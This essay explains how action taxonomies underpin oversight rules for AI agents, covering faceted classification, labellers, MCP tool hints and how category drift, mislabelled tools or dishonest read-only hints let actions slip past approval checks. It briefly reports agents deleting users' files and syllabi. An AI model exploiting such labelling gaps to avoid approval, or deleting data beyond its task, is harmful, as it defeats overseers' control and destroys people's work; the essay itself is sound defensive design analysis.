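# Action taxonomies for overseeing AI agents: how to build them, keep them stable and change them safely

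## What an action taxonomy is and how oversight rules depend on it

An action taxonomy is a system of categories for the actions that AI agents take. *No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026) defines an AI agent as a program, usually with a language model at its core, that can take actions. An action is a single tool call, by which the agent reads or changes something outside itself. A tool is a function that other software offers to the agent, such as "send e-mail" or "run database query". The call names the tool and supplies its arguments, such as the address and text of an e-mail or the query to run.

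People who deploy AI agents rarely want every action to go ahead unsupervised, but they cannot watch every action, so they write oversight rules. An oversight rule ties a category of action to a response: let the action run, ask a person first, block it or report it. A typical rule is "ask a person before any destructive action". Nearly all the difficulty in applying this rule lies in deciding which actions are destructive. For example, whether the agent stops before it overwrites a spreadsheet depends on how the vocabulary defines "destructive", who applies that definition and which tools the agent has. Any of these can change while the wording of the rule stays the same.

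### From a proposed call to a decision

Suppose an office worker tells an agent to tidy up the team's shared drive. The agent lists the folders, finds one named "Clients 2019 old", and proposes a call to the tool `delete_folder` with that folder's path as the argument. The call goes to a checking program before it reaches the drive, so nothing has happened to the folder yet.

Ordinary access control would not help here, because the worker gave the agent access to the whole drive. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) therefore places the check on the action. An agent may be allowed to read the data but not to place an order or move money based on it.

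The checking program now needs a category for the call. Whoever or whatever supplies it is the labeller. This may be the tool's author, who can attach a hint that the tool is destructive, or it may be a program, a model or another person. Labellers differ considerably in the information they use. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a language model that reads a tool's name, description and input format when the agent's software first discovers the tool, and stores the result. The model isn't given the call's arguments, so `delete_folder` gets the same category whether the folder holds client files or is empty. The annotation instructions in *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) give the labeller the user's task and the earlier steps as well as the proposed call.

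Even the full call doesn't always show what an action will affect. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* concerns junctions, a Windows feature that makes one folder appear inside another. A call that deletes a folder may then delete files stored elsewhere, and neither the tool's name nor the folder's path shows this.

Suppose the labeller assigns the category "destructive action". The program looks up the category in its rules, finds "ask", and holds the call. In *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (2026), a hold pauses execution until an approval arrives. The worker sees a prompt, reads the folder's name and decides. The call would have run at once if the labeller had chosen "routine file management", and the program would have refused it if the rule for destructive actions had been "never". Shaw's system returns the same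 three decisions as ALLOW, REQUIRE_APPROVAL and DENY.

Systems also need rules for handling conflicts and failures. When several rules match one call, Yan's program applies the most restrictive, while *Governance by Construction* uses the priority assigned to each rule. When the labeller returns nothing valid or reports low confidence, Yan's program asks a person. If the decision service does not respond, the client software in Shaw's system either refuses the call or lets it run and leaves a marker in a log, depending on its settings. By default, it lets the call run.

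The lookup only ever uses the category, so the folder and its contents affect the outcome only to the extent that the labeller considered them.

### The four parts of a category

A category has four parts, and it pays to keep them apart because each can change without the others.

| Part | What it is | In the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | The code by which rules and logs refer to the category | `ACT-04` |
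| Label | The readable name | "destructive action" |
| Definition | The text that tells a labeller what belongs | "removes or overwrites stored data" |
| Membership | The actual actions that fall under the category at a given time | The call to delete "Clients 2019 old", and others like it |

Many systems use one name as both identifier and label. *AgentTrust* (2026) sorts actions into eleven types with names such as FILE_READ, FILE_DELETE, SHELL_COMMAND and DATABASE_QUERY. Using one name is convenient, but rule authors may mistake it for the definition and assume that a rule about FILE_DELETE covers every file deletion. The rule does not apply if an agent deletes files by typing a command and the labeller puts that call under SHELL_COMMAND. The last type, UNKNOWN, is a catch-all defined only as whatever the other ten leave out, so its membership changes whenever one of theirs does.

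The division has a precedent in research on machine-readable vocabularies. Wang, Schlobach and Klein (2011), in *Concept drift and how to identify it*, define a concept's meaning by its intension (roughly, its definition), its extension (the things it applies to) and its label, and look for change in each. *On the Semantics of Concept Drift* (2016) instead follows the philosopher Gottlob Frege and places a concept's sense in its intension, so a change in what the concept applies to does not by itself change its meaning.

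If the agent deletes a hundred more folders tomorrow, the category "destructive action" gains a hundred members, but its meaning doesn't change. An oversight rule also depends on which actions are placed in the category, however. If deletions through a new tool are never placed there, the worker gets no prompt for them, even though the definition is the same. The category must keep including the same kinds of action, but the number of actions in it can grow.

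### Taxonomy, controlled vocabulary, folksonomy

People use "taxonomy" loosely for any list of categories. Strictly, a taxonomy arranges narrower categories under broader ones. For example, "delete" and "overwrite" both fall under "destructive", so a rule about destructive actions applies to both. A controlled vocabulary is a list of categories with fixed definitions that only a named body may change. A scheme can be either one without being the other.

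In August 2025, the US standards agency NIST's *Lessons Learned from the Consortium* noted that nobody had yet attempted a comprehensive taxonomy of agent tools. About 140 experts at a workshop had come up with seven ways to build one, including by function, by access, by risk and by how well an observer can monitor the tool. NIST published two sample taxonomies. One sorts tools into perception, reasoning and action. The other separates read-only tools from those that can write, and trusted settings from untrusted ones. NIST encouraged readers to adapt both to their own needs. Since nobody controls those changes, two companies can cite the same taxonomy and write rules about "action" tools, but have different sets of tools in mind.

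A folksonomy also has no predefined list of labels. It is the set of labels that arises when many people tag things freely with nobody in charge. Thomas Vander Wal proposed the word in July 2004 on a mailing list for information architects, when another member asked what to call the tagging that users did on sites like Flickr. His note *Folksonomy Coinage and Definition* (2007) describes it as "personal free tagging of information and objects" for one's own retrieval.

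Developers name and describe agent tools in much the same way. Each writes their own names and descriptions, and as Yan points out, no central authority verifies that these fully describe what the tools do. But Vander Wal's taggers had a reason to tag accurately because they wanted to find their own things again, while developers who describe tools to strangers also have other motives.

### How a rule changes meaning while its text stays the same

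The meaning of the rule "ask a person before any destructive action" can change in three ways even if nobody edits its wording.

Editing a definition in the taxonomy can change what a rule does even if the rule's wording stays the same. Suppose staff complain about too many prompts, so the maintainers change the definition of "destructive" from "removes or overwrites stored data" to "permanently removes stored data". The worker would no longer get a prompt about deleting "Clients 2019 old", because the shared drive keeps deleted folders in a recycle bin for thirty days. The new definition arguably also excludes overwriting a spreadsheet, perhaps unintentionally, even though overwritten data doesn't go to the bin. The edit may be sensible on balance, but the author of the rule may never hear of it. Shaw's system stores the policy version with every decision, which is enough to recover the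 rule's wording, but its meaning can be recovered only if the same version number also covers the definitions.

The tools may change, or new ones may appear. Suppose the drive's provider adds a tool called `sync_folders`, which makes one folder identical to another and so deletes any files the other lacks. The labeller might classify it as copying because of its name. The agent could then empty a folder without a prompt, even though nobody has changed the rule or the definition.

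Tools change quickly. Many agents get theirs through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard under which programs called servers offer tools and list them when the agent's software asks. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) compared the initial tools of a set of MCP servers with the latest versions and found that developers had modified 32.5% of them and deprecated another 22.1%. Many of the modifications were probably harmless, such as a reworded description, but it is hard to tell from outside which ones were. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) found that the registry of servers does not version the tool definitions on which users depend. A server's own version number can be unreliable too. *ProbeID* (2026) repeated identical test calls to tools on 16 MCP servers over more than two months. From day 22 onward, the same seven tools responded differently than at the start, while every server's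 recorded version stayed the same. A different response does not necessarily mean a different effect on the world, so this is stronger evidence that version numbers miss changes than that the tools became more dangerous.

Finally, labellers may apply the same definition differently. For example, two reviewers might label a call that deletes a folder of duplicate files, using a definition of "destructive" as "removes stored data". One marks the call destructive because it deletes files. The other marks it routine because no information is lost. If the second reviewer takes over from the first, the rule changes in practice, even though the vocabulary and tools stay the same.

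Even a single model can label the same tool inconsistently. Yan had the labelling model classify ten difficult tools ten times each, and five of them received different action labels across runs. Ten clear tools received the same labels every time. Yan picked the tools for contrast, so the five in ten is not an estimate of how often labels vary in general. Labelling errors also affect the rules that rely on the labels. When Yan simulated a "never" rule for each category of action, the model failed to stop 14% of the tools that belonged to the blocked category.

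"Drift" is best reserved for unplanned, unannounced changes in what a category covers. New tools and changes in labelling habits usually cause it. Edits to the vocabulary are deliberate, and they do damage when the people whose rules depend on the vocabulary are not told about them.

### How much agents act

All this matters more now that agents, by one measure, mostly use tools that modify something outside the agent. Stein's *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 tools, found that such tools rose from 27% to 65% of tool use, measured by downloads, between November 2024 and February 2026. Counts of calls give lower figures. *EPISTEME* (2026) recorded 6,998 calls by coding agents over 400 runs, and 30% of them changed something, mostly files. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic used one of its own models to label a sample of 998,481 calls from customers'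 use of its models, and the model classified 0.8% of the actions as irreversible.

The samples differ, but a good part of the gap comes from the categories. If a company takes "destructive" to mean "changes anything", a coding agent like those in *EPISTEME* will stop to ask about five times per run. If the company takes the word to mean "irreversible", and the rate in Anthropic's sample holds, the agent will ask about once in 125 calls. The second reading isn't just a stricter version of the first, because it also covers actions that few people would call destructive, such as e-mailing a customer, which is Anthropic's example of an irreversible action.

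Serious incidents can also happen when the rate is low. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports that the professor also lost a year of lecture notes. Outsiders can seldom find out where an agent is set up to stop and ask for approval. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) reviewed 63 public papers and documents about agents. How the agents reach their tools was clear in 40 of them, but where the checkpoints are was clear in only 6. Some of the other agents may have checkpoints that their makers do not describe.

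### Stable and usable

A category is stable if a rule that refers to it covers the same kinds of action over time. It is usable if different labellers can apply it in the same way with a manageable amount of effort. That effort includes the labellers' work, such as checking whether a backup exists, and the attention of the people who answer the prompts.

Shi and DiFranzo warn that constant approval can lead to habit, fatigue and superficial consent. In an experiment by Yan, 113 people supervised a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions. Participants who had to decide on each action saw 18 prompts. Those who set standing rules by category saw 10.9 on average, but they didn't reliably save time once Yan included the time spent setting the rules. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They also approved 67% of the prompts about actions outside the assigned task, compared with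 40% in the group that decided on each action. The comparison is loose because their own rules determined which prompts they saw, but it doesn't support the hope that people who see fewer prompts will answer them more carefully.

Stability and usability can conflict. Suppose the company defines a destructive action as "any call to `delete_file` or `delete_folder`". A few lines of code can apply this definition with the same result every time. But when the company adds a `sync_folders` tool, the definition no longer covers every action its author meant to include. The company could instead use "any action after which somebody has lost information that they may need". This covers `sync_folders` and also applies to later tools. However, the labeller now has to look for backups and guess who might still want the client files from 2019, and two careful labellers will often guess differently.

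Yan's tests show the same trade-off between consistency and accuracy on a small scale. Keyword matching always gives the same tool the same labels, but it matched the human annotators' full set of action labels on only 43.3% of 120 tools. The language model matched them on 72.5%, although it gave inconsistent labels to the hard tools. Its score benefited somewhat because Yan had used 20 of the 120 tools to refine its instructions.

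## Dividing actions by several characteristics at once

"Destructive" is hard to define partly because it covers several questions: whether the call removes something, whether anyone can get it back, and who else needed it. A company can use one category to cover all of these, or it can have the labeller answer each question separately and combine the answers in the rules.

Librarians have argued for most of a century over whether to use enumerative or faceted classifications. An enumerative classification lists every class in advance, and the labeller picks one. The eleven action types in *AgentTrust* are an example. A faceted classification has a few characteristics, called facets, each with a short set of values. The labeller picks a value from each facet, and the combination of values is the class.

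Glushko (2020), in *Faceted Classification*, explains the difference with a shirt shop. A physical shop has to keep each shirt in one place, so it might sort by style, then colour, then size. A customer who wants something blue must then look through every style. An online shop stores style, colour and size separately, so the customer can start with any of them. Oversight rules also need to select actions by different characteristics. A rule about payments must cover every action that moves money, and a rule about outsiders must cover every action that reaches an outsider, but a single list can be sorted first by only one of these characteristics.

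### Ranganathan's five facets

S. R. Ranganathan, an Indian mathematician turned librarian, published his Colon Classification in 1933. According to Hjørland's *Facet analysis*, he got the idea from Meccano, a construction toy he came across in a London shop in 1924. Ranganathan objected to ready-made lists on the grounds that knowledge grows in places nobody can foresee, and that new subjects "cannot therefore be enumerated here and now".

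His five facets are personality (the thing a work is mainly about), matter (a material or property), energy (a process or operation), space and time. A work on research in the cure of tuberculosis of the lungs by X-ray, conducted in India in 1950, gets the number L,45;421:6;253:f.44'N5. The punctuation mark before each code shows which facet it belongs to:

| Code | Meaning | Facet |
|---|---|---|
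| L | Medicine | None (the main class) |
| ,45 | Lungs | Personality |
| ;421 | Tuberculosis | Matter |
| :6 | Treatment | Energy |
| ;253 | X-rays | Matter |
| :f | Research | Energy |
| .44 | India | Space |
| 'N5 | 1950 | Time |

Nobody had to list this subject in advance, because the cataloguer could build its number from parts. For a similar study in another country, only the code for India would change. But the parts are less clear-cut than the notation suggests. Glushko explains the same number by putting medicine under personality and the lungs under matter, although the comma before the code for lungs marks personality. If experts can place the lungs under different facets, labellers working quickly can also assign the same characteristic to different facets.

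British librarians and scientists formed the Classification Research Group in 1952 and developed the method further. Three years later the group issued a manifesto proposing faceted classification as the basis of all information retrieval (Raghavan, 2024, *Facet, Facet Analysis and Facet-Analytic Theory*). The group replaced Ranganathan's five categories with thirteen: thing, kind, part, property, material, process, operation, patient (whatever undergoes the operation), product, by-product, agent, space and time. Many of these are roles, so the same thing can belong to different categories in different contexts. The group's example, which Hudon repeats in *Facet*, was straw, which is a thing in botany, a material in construction and a product in agriculture.

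Agent actions have the same feature. A customer's e-mail address is the patient when an agent deletes it from a contact list, but only the destination when the agent writes to the customer. A facet called "involves customer data" would have the same value for both actions. The group's list is a better starting point for actions than Ranganathan's because it separates the action, the thing acted on and the result.

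### What makes a good facet

In 1998, Louise Spiteri condensed the many rules left by Ranganathan and the group into a short model for teaching library students. Denton's *How to Make a Faceted Classification and Put It On the Web* (2003) explains the model and applies it to a supermarket's dish detergents. Spiteri held that no set of categories is fundamental to all subjects, so whoever designs a scheme has to find facets that suit the field and then test them.

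A facet should divide by one principle. In Denton's first draft, a facet called "form" had values such as dishwasher liquid, dishwasher powder and handwashing liquid. This mixed the product's physical form with whether a machine or a person does the washing, so Denton split it into two facets. For agents, a facet called "target" with the values "files", "money" and "customers" would have the same fault, since a refund involves both money and a customer.

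The values of a facet should be mutually exclusive. If two values overlap, two careful labellers can label the same action differently and both be right. Designers can check for overlap by taking each pair of values and looking for an action that fits both. For example, if a facet has the values "records" and "messages", deleting an old e-mail could fit either. The definitions have to settle such cases, perhaps by counting stored mail as a record and reserving "message" for something the agent sends.

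The values should also include one for every action. Adding "other" is a crude way to ensure this. Glushko accepts it as a way to stay open to new cases but warns against it if every new case will end up there. Denton notes that "other" is convenient for filing things but doesn't make them easy to find.

Labellers must be able to determine the value of each characteristic. A shopper can find every value in Denton's scheme on the bottle's label. A checking program can likewise read the amount of a payment from a call, but it can't read from a call who might still want the client files from 2019. The value should also stay the same over time, as a liquid detergent stays liquid on the shelf. Whether a deletion can be undone changes, because the office's recycle bin keeps a folder for only thirty days, so the definition of that value has to specify a moment, such as the time of the call.

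A facet can pass all these tests and still be useless. Hjørland quotes a logic textbook that imagines sorting rocks into those under ten grams, those from ten to twenty, and so on. The classes don't overlap and anyone with a scale can apply them, but they are useful only for calculating postage. Spiteri's model therefore includes a test of relevance. For oversight, a facet is relevant if some rule would depend on its value. The number of arguments in a call, for example, is easy to determine and never changes, but it is hard to think of a rule that would depend on it.

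Finally, facets should be independent, meaning that choosing a value in one should not restrict the choice in the others. Facets of actions are often only roughly independent, and the arithmetic has to allow for that.

### Fifteen definitions and 180 combinations

Suppose the company with the shared drive settles on four facets:

| Facet | Values | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Effect | Reads; adds; changes or removes | 3 |
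| Undoing | By the user alone; only with someone's help; not at all | 3 |
| Reach | The user; the user's team; a particular outsider; the public | 4 |
| Object | Records; messages; money; permissions; software | 5 |

The company has to define 3 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15 values, and these express 3 × 3 × 4 × 5 = 180 combinations. The gap between the two numbers widens quickly as a scheme grows. According to Glushko, the French mathematician Condorcet proposed a faceted scheme about 140 years before Ranganathan. It had five facets of ten terms each, so its 50 terms could express 100,000 combinations.

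Not all of the 180 combinations are usable. Reading a file leaves nothing to undo, so the undoing facet doesn't apply to reads. This leaves 4 × 5 = 20 combinations for reads and 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 = 120 for the other effects, or 140 in all. Some of these will never occur, but the scheme can still distinguish far more kinds of action than any list of fifteen classes.

The call to delete "Clients 2019 old" changes or removes records, affects the team, and can be undone by the user alone while the folder is in the recycle bin. A `sync_folders` call that deletes files from the same drive gets the same four values. The labeller still has to find out from another source that `sync_folders` deletes files, but can't file the tool under "copying" because the effect facet has no such value.

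Now suppose the company connects its agent to the building's door locks and heating. No existing value under "object" fits, so the company adds "physical devices". This takes one new definition and creates 3 × 3 × 4 = 36 new combinations. A rule such as "ask before anything that cannot be undone" applies to any object, so it covers device actions immediately.

An enumerative list would need up to 36 new classes to draw all the same distinctions. In practice, enumerative lists have ten or twenty broad classes, and the company would instead add a single class called "device actions". It would then need to review every existing rule. For example, a call that does permanent damage through the heating system would belong to "device actions" and not to "destructive actions", so the rule about destructive actions would miss it until someone noticed.

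Facets lose much of this advantage when a new kind of action differs in a way that none of them records. For example, an agent may start a second agent and give it a password. The scheme above would correctly record that this adds a permission, but not the more important fact that something else will now act on the company's behalf. The company needs a fifth facet for delegation. A facet with two values needs only two definitions and doubles the combinations to 360, but someone must go back over every tool the company has already labelled and add a value for it. Denton warns that changing a faceted scheme is a lot of work once people have built software on it, and advises designers to make changes easy while doing everything they can to avoid needing them.

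Hjørland raises the same difficulty as an objection to Ranganathan. New subjects may be easier to place in a faceted scheme, but not all of them are combinations of old elements. Sometimes a field acquires new concepts, and then both kinds of scheme need revision. This seems right, and it means that facets make it easy to add an agent action only when it differs from earlier ones in familiar ways.

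### NIST's two sample taxonomies

NIST's workshop covered seven ways to divide tools: by function, access, risk, ease of monitoring, reliability, modality (whether the agent uses the tool through text, robot commands or something else) and autonomy. Some participants suggested combining several taxonomies instead of choosing one, which is roughly the argument for facets. Even a single approach can include several characteristics. The one based on risk covers how much a tool matters to a possible harm, how severe the harm would be, whether the effects linger and whether anyone can reverse them.

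The sample taxonomy based on function has three purposes and eleven types of tool:

| Purpose | Types of tool |
|---|---|
| Perception | Sensors, including internal databases and internet search |
| Reasoning | Planning; analysis; resource management, including memory |
| Action | Authentication; computer use; running code; software extensions; physical extensions; human interaction; agent interaction |

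The seven types under "action" are defined by different characteristics. Authentication is a purpose, computer use and running code are means, and human interaction and agent interaction are defined by whom the agent interacts with. An agent that logs in to a supplier's website through a browser is therefore doing both authentication and computer use, and labellers have no rule for choosing between them. The three purposes also overlap. File operations come under "running code", and so under "action", although an agent that only opens a file to read it is perceiving. Such overlaps tend to lower agreement between labellers.

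This matters less for NIST's purpose of helping developers think through what their systems can do and tell others about it. It would matter a great deal to a company with the rule "ask before any use of an action tool", because the agent would then ask before opening a file.

NIST's other sample is a grid:

| Environment | Read only | Constrained write | Write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | Looking up documents to answer a question | Using the interface of one application | Coding agent in a trusted repository |
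| Untrusted | Deep research | Browser use | Computer use |

This is a small faceted scheme with two facets, five values and six combinations. It works better than the list because permissions and environment are different characteristics that can vary independently. For example, a research agent that reads the open web cannot change anything, but it may read text that somebody planted to mislead it. A coding agent in a trusted repository can make changes but is less likely to encounter such text.

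Five values are too coarse for some rules, though. Creating a folder on the shared drive and deleting one both count as writing in a trusted environment, so a rule that stops the deletion also stops the creation. NIST invites users to add finer gradations of "write". A facet for the action's effect, or one for whether it can be undone, would provide them.

### Twelve classes for banks

Banks and their supervisors need to describe agents to one another, and Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, propose a common form for doing so. Hsu is a former acting head of the US agency that supervises national banks. Their profile has four axes: how autonomous the agent is, where it works, which classes of action it may and may not take, and what controls surround it. The profile as a whole is thus faceted, but the axis for actions is an enumerative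 list of twelve classes:

| Class | Example | Stated reversibility |
|---|---|---|
| A1 Read or retrieve | Search a policy | Not applicable |
| A2 Analyse or compute | Score, simulate | Not applicable |
| A3 Draft for a person | Draft an e-mail | Fully reversible |
| A4 Recommend or route | Escalate a case | Fully reversible |
| A5 Write internal | Update a customer record | Reversible |
| A6 Submit or commit internal | Close a case | Semi-reversible |
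| A7 External communication | Notify a customer | Hard to reverse |
| A8 Transact within bounds | Block a card | Partially reversible |
| A9 Move funds | Release a wire transfer | Irreversible |
| A10 Regulatory filing | File a suspicious-activity report | Irreversible, with legal effect |
| A11 Access and infrastructure change | Alter permissions | Irreversible and risk-amplifying |
| A12 Delegate or spawn | Create a sub-agent | Amplifying |

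Reversibility can't be the only variable organising the list, though Hsu and colleagues call it the organising variable. Drafting and recommending are both fully reversible, so they must be separated by what the agent produces. External communication is defined by who receives it, and moving funds by what is moved. Delegation is in the list because it increases what the agent can do, and "amplifying" isn't a degree of reversibility. The order doesn't quite follow reversibility either, since "hard to reverse" comes before "partially reversible".

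The classes overlap because the list mixes principles. A bank that files a suspicious-activity report also communicates with an outside party, so the filing fits both A7 and A10. Most people would choose A10 because it is more specific, but the list doesn't state a rule for choosing the more specific class.

A more serious gap is that none of the twelve classes mentions deletion. Permanently deleting customer records is presumably an internal write (A5), which the table marks as reversible. A bank could prohibit A9 to A12, believing it had ruled out everything irreversible, and still permit the deletion. The profile also records reversibility in a general note next to the agent's level of autonomy, but that note describes the whole deployment, so it doesn't help anyone decide about a particular call.

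A risk committee can read the list in a minute, and its classes correspond to permissions that banks already manage, such as who may release a wire. Recording effect, object, reach and reversibility separately would take longer to explain to the committee, but it would make irreversible deletion much harder to leave out, because it is one of the combinations.

### Seven classes for insuring actions

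*Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) treats each agent action as a small insurable risk. A program prices the action before it happens and sets that amount aside from a fixed budget. If the remaining budget is too small, the program replaces the action with a safer one, such as a draft for a person to approve. The kind of replacement depends on which of seven classes the action belongs to.

Their names mix principles as freely as the banks' list does: `read_only`, `additive_write`, `modify_write`, `destructive`, `monetary_low`, `monetary_high` and `external_commit`. Unlike the banks' list, this one comes with rules for deriving the class from more basic facts about the action. The program checks whether the action binds a third party, whether it moves money and how much, whether it leaves stored data alone, adds to it or overwrites it, and whether anyone can recover what it overwrote. It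 then tries the classes in a fixed order and assigns the first that fits. An action that binds a third party is always an `external_commit`. The program considers money next, and considers the effect on data only if the action neither binds a third party nor moves money.

This makes it easy to turn the list back into facets. "Binds a third party" has two values. Money has three: none, up to a cap, and above the cap. Stored data has four: unchanged, added to, overwritten but recoverable, and overwritten for good. These nine definitions give 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 combinations, and the seven classes divide them as follows:

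| Class | Third party | Money | Stored data | Combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `external_commit` | Yes | Any | Any | 12 |
| `monetary_high` | No | Above the cap | Any | 4 |
| `monetary_low` | No | Up to the cap | Any | 4 |
| `destructive` | No | None | Overwritten for good | 1 |
| `modify_write` | No | None | Overwritten, recoverable | 1 |
| `additive_write` | No | None | Added to | 1 |
| `read_only` | No | None | Unchanged | 1 |

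The fixed order gives every action exactly one class, so the list passes the tests of exclusion and coverage. But, like the shirt shop, it does this by putting one characteristic first, which hides the others. Half of the combinations end up in `external_commit`.

Some of the hidden characteristics are dangerous. Suppose a shop's agent merges two accounts of the same customer by moving five dollars of store credit to the newer account and permanently deleting the older one with its order history. Money moves and the amount is below the cap, so the class is `monetary_low`. Chen treats this class as approved in advance, so the action runs at once and uses none of the budget. Without the five dollars, the same deletion would be `destructive`, and the program would count it against the budget and hold it back if the budget were too small.

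To catch such cases, a rule writer could say "ask before anything that binds a third party or overwrites data for good". Written in facets, this rule covers 15 of the 24 combinations. The closest rule written in classes, "ask before `external_commit` and `destructive`", covers 13. It misses the two combinations in which a permanent deletion also moves money, one below the cap and one above it.

Facets can also resolve disagreements over labels. Chen lists booking a flight under `monetary_high` in one place and under `external_commit` in another. By the paper's rules it should be `external_commit`, since a booking binds the airline, but both labels describe the booking accurately. The faceted version avoids the choice by recording "yes" for third party and "above the cap" for money.

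Each area of business has its own cap, so `monetary_high` may cover a $200 refund in one company and not in another, even though the label and the rules are the same. Chen has each contract declare its cap publicly, records the cap in a permanent log and keeps it from rising with the remaining budget. Any facet that turns a number into "low" or "high" needs similar precautions.

### Names for useful combinations

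The obvious objection to facets is that they make more work for everybody. The labeller makes four judgements about each action instead of one. If each judgement is right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, all four are right only about 81% of the time. An office worker setting up an agent wants to say "don't delete anything important" rather than work through a grid of 180 combinations. Librarians have met this resistance too. Denton cites three problems that Barbara Kwasnik, who studies classification, found with facets: it is hard to choose the right ones, express how they relate to each other, and picture the whole.

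The objection is partly wrong, because nobody has to write 180 rules. Each rule includes only the facets it depends on. "Ask before anything that cannot be undone" is a single condition that covers 60 combinations, and it still works if the labeller gets the object wrong.

The rest of the objection is fair, and the usual answer is to name the combinations people need most. The company might define "destructive" as "changes or removes something, and the user alone cannot undo it". The worker can then write rules about destructive actions as before, without having to see the facets. The name covers 40 combinations, and anyone can look up its definition.

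*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) scores whole agents, not single actions, on twelve dimensions with three levels each, so 36 definitions express 531,441 combinations. It then reduces these to low, medium and high risk tiers. An agent is high risk if it scores 3 on any dimension, and low risk only if it scores 1 on all of them.

Going by the twelve scores alone, one combination is low risk, 4,095 are medium and the other 527,345, or 99.2%, are high, because a single high score is enough to make an agent high risk. This doesn't mean that 99% of agents are high risk, since real agents aren't spread evenly over the combinations. But an assistant that only answers questions from public documents is high risk if it has long-term memory, and so is an agent that commands a fleet of others and carries out transactions. Liu and colleagues sensibly chose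 this approach so that averaging can't hide one serious risk, but the label "high risk" on its own gives a rule writer very little information.

Even a few named combinations create work, because somebody has to maintain each definition. When the company adds "physical devices" to its objects, someone has to check every name whose formula mentions objects. The formula for "destructive" doesn't, so that name needs no change. Names can also overlap. A large payment to a supplier may count as both a "payment" and an "outside commitment", so the company needs a rule for conflicts, such as applying the most restrictive response.

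People will also read the name without checking the formula. In the company's scheme, deleting the folder "Clients 2019 old" doesn't count as destructive, because the worker can restore it from the recycle bin. A manager who sees "no destructive actions this month" in a summary may well conclude that the agent deleted nothing. The log should keep the values of all four facets next to the name, so that the manager can look up the deletions and the company can work out which past actions a new definition of "destructive" would have covered.

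## How an action gets its label

A faceted scheme still needs a labeller to fill in the values for each call. The labeller may be the tool's author, a fixed program that reads the call's arguments, a model that reads a written policy, or a person. The author knows the tool's code but can't tell which of a company's clients still matter. The office worker who uses the tool can, but has never seen the code. Many systems therefore combine several labellers and start with the one that uses the fewest resources.

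### Hints from the tool's author

An author labels a tool once for everybody who will ever use it, so the label adds no cost to each call. Under the Model Context Protocol, authors can attach four yes-or-no hints to a tool. The protocol has had them since March 2025. Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, a reference page for programmers, defines each hint and gives the value that a client (the agent's software) should assume if the author leaves it blank. A March 2026 post on the Model Context Protocol blog adds what a client might do with a "yes":

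| Hint | Meaning of "yes" | If blank | Possible response to "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool creates, updates and deletes nothing | No | Skip the confirmation prompt |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may do more than add things | Yes | Warn the user before the call |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the same call has no further effect | No | Retry after a failure |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with an open-ended set of outside entities, as web search does | Yes | Check the output for untrusted content |

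The hints work like facets, with 16 possible combinations. Destructiveness and idempotence matter mainly for tools that change something, so about ten combinations are useful, two for read-only tools and eight for the rest.

`delete_folder` is destructive. It is also idempotent, because deleting a folder twice does no more than deleting it once. "Destructive" here covers any change that isn't purely an addition, even one that can be undone, so it also covers a tool that corrects typos. Authors may find "open world" harder to apply. According to the post, "external" might mean outside the company's network or outside the local machine, depending on where the server runs, so two careful authors could label the same shared drive differently.

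### Whether an untrusted hint is any use

Tool authors may mislabel their tools through carelessness or dishonesty. A server can mark a tool as read-only even if the tool deletes files, because the protocol doesn't check the hint against the code. The current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), therefore requires clients to treat hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

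Reviewers of the original proposal disagreed about whether such hints were useful. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, thought the information would be very useful if clients could trust it, but wondered how they could use it otherwise. Basil Hosmer argued that clients should ignore everything of this kind from an untrusted server, even a tool's display title. The maintainers compromised by calling every field a hint, making distrust the default and letting each client decide how much weight to give the hints.

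The cautious defaults strengthen Hosmer's position. A client already assumes the worst when a hint is blank, so a filled-in hint either matches that assumption or makes the client less careful. The first tells a cautious client nothing new, and the second is what a dishonest author would want. A client that follows the defaults strictly therefore gains nothing from untrusted hints when it decides whether to ask for confirmation.

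Real clients are often less strict, though. A client that would normally run an unlabelled tool can sensibly stop if the author marks the tool as destructive, because few authors have a reason to exaggerate the danger of their own work. A hint can also help a client that has other evidence. For example, a read-only hint on a tool called `delete_folder` is a reason to look more closely. So an untrusted hint can justify more care but not skipping a prompt.

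The company still has to decide which servers to trust. It can reasonably rely on hints from a server its own staff wrote and treat hints from a downloaded server as information only. According to the blog post, most clients made no such distinction in March 2026 and treated any installed server as trusted. None of them showed the hints in approval prompts.

Hints are also often missing. The protocol's own example server had them on only one of its 18 tools until May 2026, when olaservo (2026) added them to the rest in *feat(everything): add tool-level annotations to get-annotated-message*.

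Five proposals to add more hints were open in March 2026. One, by GitHub and OpenAI staff, would mark how sensitive data is and how far to trust it. Another would add a broad set of hints for governance, and the other three would each add a single hint, for unsafe output, secrets or trust. In April, Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter* set up a discussion group with four drafts on its agenda.

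In late November, the Model Context Protocol index of proposals listed none of these as accepted or final. The next version of the specification is due on 30 March 2027, and under the release calendar a proposal must be final by mid-January to be included. Any new hint that misses that deadline will have to wait until at least September. Anyone writing rules for off-the-shelf clients now should assume that only the four existing hints are available.

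### Why a tool's name is too coarse

An oversight rule has to apply to individual calls, but even a truthful hint describes only the tool. The specification's examples include `execute_sql`, which takes a database query as an argument. One query might count the customer records and another might delete them all, but the tool's name, description and hints are the same for both.

A tool that can do several things has to be labelled by the most harmful of them if the label is to be honest. *SEP-1862* (SamMorrowDrums, 2025) gives the example of `manage_files`, which must carry the destructive hint because it can delete files. The user then gets a needless prompt when the agent only has to read a file. The proposal, one of four drafts on the group's agenda, would let the client send the intended arguments to the server before making the call. The server would return the tool's definition with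 hints for that use, so a read would be marked read-only. The general hints would remain as a fallback.

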